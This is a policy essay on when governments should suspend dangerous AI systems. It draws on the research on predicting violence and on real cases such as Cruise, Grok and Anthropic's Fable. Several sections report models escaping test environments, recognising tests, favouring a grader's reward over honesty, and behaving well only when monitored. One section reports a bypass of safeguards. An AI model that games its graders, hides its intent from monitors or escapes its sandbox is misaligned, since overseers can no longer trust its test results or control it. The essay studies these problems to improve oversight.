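Other proposals in Congress describe the required level of danger in words instead of numbers. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined in November, would give the government emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senate negotiators want the government to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Such wording can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the law was written, but it also lets officials decide case by case how much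 danger is enough. This makes written reasons and a right of appeal more important.

Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), national authorities can already require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act takes its definition of risk from product law, under which a product presents a risk if its danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended use. Authorities can therefore weigh benefits against harms, and they can act before anyone has been hurt.

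For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model when "necessary and appropriate". If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act mostly exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so an escape from a laboratory could cause the same kind of argument in the EU as in the United States.

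*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems and protect national security. They proposed a "last-resort power", which requires that every other option has been tried or ruled out but doesn't specify how dangerous a system must be. The government rejected the proposal within days. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's reply that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off".

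The government's reason was that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if it stayed available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC. In terms of the test, the government thinks e is close to zero, so no level of danger would be enough to justify a block. This is persuasive for an attack launched from abroad, but less so for a faulty model in British hospitals, where a British block would remove most of the danger to patients.

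In October the government sought other powers through an amendment meant to help officials find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspections could give the government a better estimate of r, but they don't stop a dangerous system.

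The next table applies the main thresholds to three cases. Most of these texts are drafts or outlines, so the entries are only rough readings.

| | The June bypass of Fable's safeguards | The July break-in at Hugging Face | A 1 in 1,000 monthly chance of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | Probably, but open to dispute | Not before an incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably not | Only if far worse harm was imminent | Only if a judge called the risk imminent |
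| SAFE AI Act outline | Depends on "serious and immediate" | Depends on "serious and immediate" | Serious, but perhaps not immediate |
| California's report | Only if Anthropic refused to act | Only if OpenAI refused to act | Only in an emergency |
| EU AI Act | Possibly | Unclear, because of the exemption for testing | Possibly |

### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about facts, and better records would help. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The state would have issued dozens of shutdown orders if every escape led to one, and possibly none if it had to wait for 50 deaths.

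It would help to know how often an escape leads to something much worse. Suppose there have been 30 escapes and no disasters. A standard statistical rule estimates the highest disaster rate reasonably consistent with that record by dividing three by the number of escapes, which gives 10%. One escape in ten could still end in disaster, and even that estimate assumes future escapes will resemble past ones. If companies had to report every escape and act of concealment, including harmless ones, researchers could narrow this range much faster than by waiting for catastrophes.

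The same records would help to show whether warning signs precede serious harm. If a system nearly always escapes or deceives a monitor before serious harm occurs, the law can require such a sign before officials act, with little added risk. If some disasters happen without warning, officials need the power to act on forecasts. The answer may differ between loss of control and misuse, in which case a single threshold for both would be a mistake.

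Researchers also know too little about the losses that suspensions cause. A study of Fable's customers during the June withdrawal could measure how much work they lost, how many switched to a rival model, and whether the people blocked from misusing Fable found the same help elsewhere. That would provide rough values for L, a and e from a real suspension.

Even with perfect figures, some of the disagreement would remain. Two legislators could agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and that suspending it would halve that risk at a cost of $300 million a month. The public would then pay about $6 trillion for each disaster prevented. One legislator might think this absurd, while the other might think it a fair price for insurance against something from which the country might not recover.

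## How well the danger can be predicted

A threshold is only useful if someone can tell whether a system has crossed it. Unless the law allows action only after an incident, someone has to predict the danger. Such predictions have been made longest about people, with mostly discouraging results.

### The Baxstrom patients

New York kept a prisoner named Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital for mentally ill offenders after his sentence ended. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that this had denied him equal protection of the law, and the state moved 967 patients affected by the ruling to ordinary mental hospitals. They had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals and were considered some of the most dangerous mental patients in New York. Yet Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* reports that only 20% of them assaulted anyone over the next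 four and a half years, and only 24 went back to a secure hospital.

Most of these patients were not living freely. Four years after the move, about half were still in ordinary mental hospitals, 27% were in the community and 14% had died, according to *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972). Many were also middle-aged by then, and people tend to become less violent as they age. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if the state had freed them at 25, though it does show that most of them didn't need maximum security.

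Researchers looked more closely at 98 of the patients who later returned to the community. Fourteen of them became violent, and those under 50 with more serious criminal records were the most likely to do so. Detaining all 36 people in that group would have stopped 11 of the 14 but also confined 25 who did nothing violent.

Steadman also describes a more direct test of psychiatrists' forecasts. Court-appointed psychiatrists had assessed a group of New York defendants who were unfit to stand trial, rating some as dangerous and others as not. Within three years, police had arrested 14% of the released "dangerous" defendants for a violent crime and 16% of the others, so the ratings were no better than chance at predicting these arrests.

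Steadman thinks the public kept its faith in psychiatrists partly because their mistakes were hard to see while harmless patients stayed locked up.

### Wrong two times out of three

The psychologist John Monahan reviewed this research in *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981). He concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one of every three predictions of violence over several years. The predictions concerned people in institutions who had been violent before and had been diagnosed with a mental illness. In the Supreme Court case *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the majority called Monahan the leading thinker on the subject, and the dissent relied on his finding.

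Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, objects that a forecaster who is wrong two times out of three can still have some ability to predict violence. In one of the studies Monahan reviewed, 35% of the 49 offenders whom clinicians in Massachusetts judged dangerous went on to commit violence, compared with 8% of the 386 they judged safe. Steadman had criticised this study because the researchers didn't allow for how long each person had been free, so the "dangerous" group may simply have had more time to offend.

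Mossman prefers a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen violent person a higher score than a randomly chosen nonviolent one. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method has an AUC of 1. The four long-term studies that Mossman could reanalyse averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. On average, clinicians did better than chance, but not by enough for their predictions to be a comfortable basis for locking people up.

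### Selective incapacitation

In 1982, Peter Greenwood of the research institute RAND proposed selective incapacitation, a policy under which courts would use forecasts to give longer prison terms to the offenders likely to commit the most crimes and shorter terms to the rest. *Criminal Careers and Career Criminals* reports his estimate that a simple seven-item scale could help California cut robberies by 20% without holding more prisoners.

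Auerhahn (1999), in *Selective Incapacitation and the Problem of Prediction*, repeated Greenwood's research with a representative sample of 2,188 California prisoners and found that his scale performed "extremely poorly". Greenwood and Turner (1987), in *Selective Incapacitation Revisited*, had already shown that arrest rates alone could not identify the most active offenders, even in hindsight. Someone with few arrests may commit few crimes, or may be good at avoiding the police. AI incident records have the same weakness, since a developer that monitors its models badly will have fewer incidents to report.

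Auerhahn adds that researchers generally agree Greenwood's scale is good at identifying people who rarely offend. An overcrowded prison that has to release some inmates could use it to choose which ones.

### Modern risk-assessment tools

Clinicians now use structured tools, which either calculate risk from a fixed list of factors or guide a professional through the list. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results on nine such tools from 73 samples with 24,847 people in 13 countries. The average follow-up was just over four years.

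The tools for predicting violence gave a moderate or high risk rating to 92% of the people who later became violent, but also to 64% of those who didn't. In the typical sample, 41% of the people with that rating went on to commit violence, compared with about 32% of the whole sample, so the rating added little information. A state that detained people on this basis would have to hold about two to prevent one violent offence. A low-risk rating was more informative, because 91% of those who received one stayed nonviolent. Fazel and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support using these tools as the sole basis for detention or release.

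Later research has found little improvement. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people who had left secure hospitals. The four tools with enough good data on violent reoffending had average AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72. This is close to Mossman's figure for the old clinical studies, although the patients and methods differ too much for a strict comparison. Ogonah and colleagues judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias.

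A tool can also become less accurate over time. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (Sivak, Forsman and colleagues, 2026) tested a Swedish tool called FoVOx on 767 patients discharged between 2014 and 2023. Its AUC was about 0.7, down from 0.77 among the patients used to develop it.

FoVOx's results also depend heavily on where a hospital sets the cut-off. If the hospital flagged every patient with an estimated risk above 5%, it would flag 70% of those who committed a violent crime within a year, but also 43% of the others. With a cut-off of 20%, it would flag only 2% of those who committed a violent crime and 1% of the others.

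The record is even worse for terrorism, which is rare and grave and so resembles an AI catastrophe more than ordinary assault does. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* found six studies that compared a tool's ratings with what extremists had done. All six looked back at known cases, and none showed that the tool could predict what extremists would do.

### Why most flagged systems could be harmless

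Part of the difficulty would remain even with much better tests than these, because when few AI systems are dangerous, most of those flagged can be false alarms. Suppose that 1 AI system in 200 is dangerous enough to justify suspension, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 11 of every 12 systems it flags would then not be dangerous enough to suspend.

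In a hypothetical group of 20,000 systems, 100 are dangerous, and a test flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 19,900 harmless systems, which is 995. Only about 8% of the 1,085 flagged systems are dangerous.

In general, the share of flagged systems that are dangerous is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of all systems that are dangerous (the base rate), s is the share of dangerous systems that the test catches, and f is the share of harmless systems that it wrongly flags. The table changes one of these at a time.

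| | Dangerous systems flagged | Harmless systems flagged | Share of flagged systems that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 995 | 8% |
| Test catches 99% of dangerous systems | 99 | 995 | 9% |
| Test wrongly flags 1% of harmless systems | 90 | 199 | 31% |
| Test wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless systems | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 1 system in 20 is dangerous | 900 | 950 | 49% |

Catching more of the dangerous systems hardly changes the share of flagged systems that are dangerous, because harmless systems heavily outnumber dangerous ones. Reducing false alarms or raising the base rate helps much more. A higher base rate is why the tools that Fazel and colleagues studied were right 41% of the time when they flagged someone, even though they flagged most harmless people. A regulator can raise the base rate by testing only systems that already give some cause for concern, such as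 models with a known way around their safeguards.

A second test also helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it is equally accurate, it will flag 81 of the 90 dangerous systems and about 50 of the 995 harmless ones that the first test flagged, so 62% of the systems that fail both will be dangerous. Repeating the same test would help less, because a harmless system that failed it once would probably fail again for the same reason.

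The test is much better at clearing systems. It misses 10 of the 100 dangerous ones, but nearly 19,000 systems pass, so a system that passes has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being dangerous, down from 1 in 200 before testing.

For AI, though, nobody knows the base rate. It isn't clear which systems to count, since small chatbots and the most capable agents hardly belong in the same group. Monahan pointed out a similar problem with people whom the police refer for detention as dangerous. Nobody can learn how often such people turn violent unless someone is willing to leave some of them free.

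### Whether machines are easier to predict

A developer can make copies of a model, run each of them through the same situation, then change one detail and run them again. A psychiatrist can't send a patient home a thousand times to see how often he attacks his brother. If a copy does something terrible in a well-sealed simulation, nobody gets hurt, but the seal can fail, as Hugging Face learned in July when agents escaped from an OpenAI test.

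A model's weights stay the same unless someone changes them, whereas a patient may stop taking his medication or lose his job. For some dangers, the regulator needs to know only what a model can do. A tester who gets usable instructions for a pathogen out of a model has shown that the model can produce them.

Even a large number of tests can miss a rare failure. If a model does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing no such failure. Over 100 million customer tasks, the same model will cause serious harm about 100 times. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure, and those tests would have to resemble real use.

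The way a model is used also changes, as customers connect it to new tools, give it longer tasks and combine it with other models. FoVOx was less accurate when researchers tested it on a newer group of patients. A chatbot's safety test could similarly easily become outdated when the chatbot starts managing someone's bank account.

Misuse also brings back the problem of predicting what people will do. Tests may show exactly how much help a model would give a terrorist, but the danger also depends on how many terrorists ask for it. Officials might be able to estimate that number without knowing who the terrorists are, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. But insurers have records of many fires, and there are no such records for attacks with AI-designed pathogens.

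### Models that recognise a test

AI models can behave unusually well when they are being tested, as a prisoner may just before a parole hearing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call behaviour that undermines human control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

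Running a test ten thousand times reduces the influence of chance, but if the model behaves well because it recognises the test, every run will mislead the developer in the same way.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to get around this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied a side effect of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that an automated grader scores highly. A model trained this way may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell the difference by watching the model.

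To solve this, they trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs. One copy learned from invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other from documents saying the reverse. Then they gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The first copy would lean towards honesty if it followed only its developers' wishes, and towards finishing the task if it followed the grader.

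They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. On a wider set of coding tests, the snapshots tended to side more with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

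No psychiatrist could run this experiment on a patient. Ordinary testing would miss what it reveals, because the late snapshot would have looked very honest to anyone who tested it only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But the snapshots were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the experiment measured responses to planted beliefs, not harm in real use. Højmark and colleagues also found that models can game tests for reward-seeking when they recognise them. This is one reason the researchers planted the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt.

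### Watching a model in use

Monitoring a model after release avoids some of these problems, because the model is doing real tasks for real customers. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. But in tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 snapshots mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of cases and acted to please it in 39% to 42%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed some of those actions. Researchers can also look for signs of reasoning about a grader in a model's internal activity.

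A model that seeks a grader's approval may treat a monitor as another grader. It could then behave well when it expects to be monitored, and the monitor's records would make the model look safer than it is.

False alarms are also a bigger problem for monitors, because dangerous conversations are probably much rarer than dangerous systems. If one conversation in a million is dangerous and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will produce about a thousand false alarms for every real one, and someone has to check them all. Casper and Mindermann report that developers increasingly give oversight work to other AI systems, and warn that the people in charge may struggle to verify that work.

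### False alarms and missed dangers

Whether an 8% chance that a flagged system is dangerous justifies suspending it depends on how much harm would come from suspending a safe system or leaving a dangerous one running. Mossman gives the example of an airport metal detector that catches 99.9% of passengers with weapons and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If one passenger in a thousand carries a weapon, 99% of the alarms are false. Hardly anyone minds, because a false alarm delays a passenger by a minute, while a missed gun could lead to the deaths of everyone on the plane.

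The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Let C be the loss from suspending a harmless system, and M the net loss from leaving a dangerous one running. Suspending all 1,085 flagged systems is better than suspending none if 90 × M is greater than 995 × C, which means M has to be more than 11 times C. If the test wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless systems, the ratio would fall to just over 2.

Criminal law, by contrast, treats imprisoning an innocent person as far worse than freeing a guilty one. Steadman cites the maxim that it is better to let 1,000 guilty people go free than to imprison one innocent person. If an AI system has no claim to liberty, a regulator can ignore the maxim and simply compare the harm of a missed danger with the harm of a needless suspension. For a customer-service bot that sometimes misquotes prices, a missed danger probably isn't 11 times as bad as a needless suspension.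 For a model that would cause a $1 trillion disaster, the disaster would cost more than 3,000 times as much as a needless $300 million suspension, so even a much weaker forecast would justify suspending it.

This doesn't justify suspending every flagged system. In the example, a regulator that did so would shut down about one system in 18, nearly all of them harmless. A second test with different weaknesses would clear most of the harmless systems, but it would also clear 9 of the 90 dangerous ones. If the danger is grave and the second test takes only a few days, the regulator could suspend the flagged systems during the test.

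People who make these decisions rarely have equal reason to avoid both errors, restricting something harmless and leaving something dangerous unrestricted. In 1974 an Albany newspaper questioned the qualifications of New York's mental health officials after released patients were linked to two alleged murders, a suicide and a 20-minute outburst in court. Keeping harmless patients in locked wards produced no comparable incidents for a newspaper to report. Officials who regulate AI may feel the same pressure to restrict too many systems. Developers have the opposite incentive, since a needless suspension costs them revenue at once, while a missed danger may hurt someone else.

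Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. In 2025, several companies faced a similar dilemma when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, even though nobody had shown that the models were dangerous.

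### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful study would compare models' test results before release with the serious incidents they caused afterwards. Developers would record their forecasts in advance, and independent researchers would count the incidents, adjusting for how much each model was used. Without that adjustment, a popular model would look more dangerous than an obscure one, just as the Massachusetts offenders who had been free for longer may have looked more violent.

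If models that failed their tests later caused no more harm than models that passed, as with the New York psychiatrists' 14% and 16%, suspending a model on a forecast would be hard to defend. Regulators would then do better to wait for an incident or for proof of a dangerous ability. Early suspension would have a much stronger basis if the models that failed caused ten times as much harm as those that passed.

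For the gravest dangers, however, such a study would take too long. Suppose again that 1 system in 200 is dangerous. To estimate the share of dangerous systems that a test catches, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 35 dangerous systems, and so about 7,000 systems in all. If developers released 100 a year, the study would take 70 years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting less serious incidents, such as wrong prices, but a test that predicts those well may not predict sabotage.

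A quicker way to check a test is to deliberately train some models to have a known dangerous tendency, mix them with ordinary models, and see whether testers who don't know which is which can find them. Højmark and colleagues checked their own method on models with known aims, and found that a model trained to cheat for reward was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original model. Repeating the blind trial with many models and several independent teams would give estimates of how many dangerous models a test catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags. These estimates might be too optimistic, because a planted danger may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

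None of this would reveal the base rate, which depends on what developers build. Regulators could learn more about it by letting a small number of users try some models with moderate warning signs, then gradually expanding access if nothing goes wrong. Casper and Mindermann recommend a similar approach, modelled on clinical trials, for studying AI's effects on mental health. It would be reckless to release a model that might help someone start a pandemic, even to a few users, so the base rate for the worst dangers will probably remain a matter of judgement.

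## Whether a lesser measure would do, and whether switching off works

A regulator could predict a system's danger correctly and still be wrong to switch it off, because a milder measure might have removed the danger with less disruption, or the danger might have continued without the system. Governments and companies have restricted enough AI systems to check both possibilities against real cases, although nobody designed the restrictions as experiments.

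| System | Measure | Length | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's robotaxis, California, 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | No end date; Cruise never got them back | Meeting the regulator's requirements |
| Rite Aid's facial recognition, US, 2023 | Ban on one use by one company | Five years | A programme of testing and monitoring |
| Grok's image editing, 2026 | A paywall, then a filter | No end date | None |
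| The whole of Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia, 2026 | National block | 12 days and about three weeks | New safeguards from the company |
| A language model at Denmark's police intelligence service, 2026 | Closure | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Withdrawal from all users | Two to three weeks | A filter for Fable; government approval of users for Mythos |

### Robotaxis in San Francisco

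On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October (California DMV, 2023).

Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023) reports that the department suspended the permits because it thought the cars were not safe for public use and because it thought Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had shown them video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired found that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not described the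 dragging.

Officials had already tried a lesser measure. In August, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the department asked the company to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night. San Francisco had also asked another state regulator to require robotaxis to meet safety requirements before expanding, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A smaller fleet has fewer accidents, but each remaining car would still have tried to pull over if someone were underneath it.

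The suspension let Cruise keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver, who could have stopped the car from pulling over. But the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. GM Authority (2023) reported that the department would restore the suspended permits only once Cruise had met its requirements to the department's satisfaction. Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless service in the rest of the country. General Motors left the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition.

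### Facial recognition in Rite Aid's shops

Between 2012 and 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed or searched innocent customers, or called the police on them. The system sometimes flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the country. False matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

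In December 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier.

Rite Aid had already stopped using the system, so the ban could only prevent it from starting again. Most of the FTC's complaints were about failures the company could have corrected, such as not testing the system's accuracy, using poor photographs and not training its staff properly. An order to keep the system off until it passed a test would have dealt with these, and could have lasted one year or ten. A fixed five-year ban looks more like a penalty, although it spares the regulator from having to assess a company it had good reason to distrust.

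The order also applied only to Rite Aid. A customer whom its system had mistaken for a thief could still encounter similar software at another chain. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, while the ban was still in force.

### Grok's pictures of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the photographs were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

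X first allowed only paying subscribers to generate images in public replies. The British prime minister's office complained that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. A few days later, X said it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothes. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked the entire chatbot.

The number of images on X fell sharply after the paywall, which suggests that even a poorly targeted restriction can prevent much of a harm when most misuse is casual. The filter was better targeted but unreliable. When Reuters journalists later asked Grok for sexualised pictures of people and told it that those people had not consented, it complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round of tests.

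X could have stopped the abuse by turning off image editing until the filter worked, while leaving the rest of Grok running. Malaysia and Indonesia therefore did more than the danger required when they blocked the whole chatbot, but they could not turn off one function from outside. A government can choose only among measures it can enforce, so if a company refuses to turn off the dangerous function, blocking the whole system may be the least restrictive measure available.

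### A language model at a Danish intelligence service

A Danish watchdog closed an AI system at PET, the country's police intelligence service, after security problems came to light, according to Støyva (2026), in *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste*. The reason was that the system had stored personal data that employees could retrieve by prompting it, according to a Danish social media post about the watchdog's report, reproduced in PulseAugur's *Danish intelligence agency PET shuts down AI system over data leak risks*.

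Whether closure was necessary depends on where the data was. If the system kept it in a separate database, PET could have deleted the records and restarted the system. If the model learned the data in training, the data was in its weights, and there is no reliable way to remove a particular fact from weights and prove it is gone. In either case, restricting access to fewer employees would have reduced the risk but left the data in place.

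Closure doesn't seem to be the watchdog's usual response. Its report on Denmark's other main intelligence service, *Forsvarets Efterretningstjeneste Redegørelse 2025* (Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne, 2026), describes 16 completed checks, 12 of which gave no cause for comment. Wherever the service had broken the rules, it had started to fix the problem or promised to.

### One model for two groups of users

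Anthropic's release of Fable to the public and Mythos to approved organisations is the clearest attempt to restrict a dangerous ability without withdrawing the model.

The June withdrawal tested this arrangement. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which let it discover software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. The bypass narrowed the difference between the two services, because anyone who knew it could get some of what Anthropic meant to reserve for Mythos.

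The government let some "trusted" American companies use Mythos, the more dangerous service, after two weeks, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable, the weaker version, returned to the public a few days later. This order makes sense if the danger depends on the users as much as on the model, because a few dozen companies that want to repair their own software pose less of a threat than millions of strangers with a weaker model.

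It also suggests that a full withdrawal was unnecessary from the start. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The government had meant to exclude only foreign nationals, but nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users, because it left American criminals with access and excluded defenders in allied countries. A list of approved organisations would have been better, and the companies and the government could have drawn one up in advance. The graduated response plans in the AI Kill Switch Act would require this kind of preparation.

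Limiting a model to approved customers has its own problems. An employee of an approved company can misuse the model or lose a password, and a small hospital with badly protected computers may never be approved. Approval also gives officials influence over which companies get the best tools. According to AP, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers for a time, at the administration's request.

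Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one model offered in two versions, with organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research able to apply for Mythos.

### Leaving hacking out of a model's training

A filter or a list of approved users works only while the developer controls the service. The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data instead. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous version's 33%.

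Without the removal, the new model would have improved on its predecessor by 57.5 points. It improved by 48, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability. The removal also roughly doubled the number of the test's tasks that the model fails, which could matter if an attack has to succeed at many steps in a row. If an attack had ten steps, each as hard as an average task in the test and independent of the others, the chance of completing them all would fall from about 37% to about 12%. But real attackers can retry a failed step, so the benefit is probably smaller.

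Hacking may be an especially hard ability to remove because so much of it is ordinary programming. A model that can find a flaw in order to fix it can usually find the same flaw for an attacker. Removing dangerous knowledge looks more promising in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after extensive further training on such texts, but they could use dangerous information given in the prompt.

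Removing training data therefore makes a model somewhat less dangerous without taking anything away from most users, and nobody can undo it with a clever prompt. But judging by Moonshot's figures, it would be a poor substitute for withdrawal if a model's hacking ability were already dangerous enough to justify withdrawing it.

### When a repair is enough

The sceptics' claim that developers can usually repair a machine's faults is partly true of Cruise. About five weeks after the accident, the company recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay where they were after certain collisions instead of pulling over. If a faulty response to collisions had been the only problem, a few months' suspension might have been enough.

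But the company still had to show that the repair worked. Cruise estimated that, before the change, a similar accident with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident from driving alone that the rate was now below one per 10 million miles, it would have needed about 30 million miles without such an accident, but its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver in total.

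Evidence that this kind of repair works has to come from re-creating the accident. Engineers can simulate the same collision thousands of times with the woman in slightly different positions and check that the car stays still. They also need to look for new faults. Cars pull over after a minor bump so that other traffic doesn't hit them, so a car that stays still too often could cause other accidents.

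The department's other ground was that it thought Cruise had withheld part of a video, which was unrelated to the software. Cruise held most of the evidence about its cars, so the department had little reason to trust the company's simulations. Someone independent could have repeated them. The less a regulator trusts a developer, the more of the evidence should come from outsiders.

Repairing the known fault may also leave similar faults in place. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training its most advanced models with access to tools, and stopped running them with that access, after an agent got out of its training environment. The company closed the gap the agent had used and said it would look for others before resuming, according to Computerworld's *Løbsk AI-agent får OpenAI til at trække nødbremsen* (2026). Requiring a search for other gaps is better than only closing the known one, though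 no search can prove that none remain. OpenAI also set this condition itself and judged whether it had met it.

A reasonable set of conditions for a system's return would therefore be that

1. the original fault no longer appears when testers re-create it
2. people outside the company have tried variations that its engineers did not choose
3. the repair has not created a danger of similar size
4. the system returns to a few users first, with an agreed sign of trouble that would stop it again.

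When a regulator suspends an AI system, it should write down the tests for lifting the suspension. If the only condition is that officials must be satisfied, the company can't tell what it has to do, and cautious officials may never be satisfied. But a company that knows the exact tests can train its system to pass them, so the regulator should publish the standard and keep some of the test cases secret.

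Repairing a system is the weakest substitute for taking it out of use when the system can do harm before the repair is finished. Rite Aid could have turned its cameras off while it trained its staff, with almost no loss to its customers. A hospital model that occasionally recommends a fatal dose could stay in use during repairs if a pharmacist checked every dose, which takes time but keeps most of the benefit. If the pharmacists missed too many of the model's errors, the hospital would have to turn it off.

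### Why someone replaces a jailed drug dealer

Even a necessary suspension can fail to reduce harm, just as jailing drug dealers often fails to. A jailed dealer's customers still want to buy, so a rival or a new recruit can take his place, and if drugs become scarce, the higher price makes dealing more attractive. Jailing a burglar who works alone, by contrast, prevents most of the burglaries he would have committed, because nobody was waiting to take over from him.

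The same thing happens online. Police closed Silk Road, a website for buying illegal drugs, in October 2013. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) tracked sales on Silk Road and its rivals, and found that trade recovered quickly as buyers and sellers moved to other sites.

Whether a suspended AI model resembles the burglar or the dealer, whose customers find another seller, depends mostly on whether anyone wants the harm. Nobody wants a medical model to recommend a fatal dose. If a regulator suspends it, doctors will look for another source of advice, but not for one with the same fault, so the harm falls unless the replacement happens to be just as bad. When California suspended Cruise's robotaxis, passengers in San Francisco could switch to Waymo, whose record looks better than that of human drivers, so some of them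 may have ended up safer.

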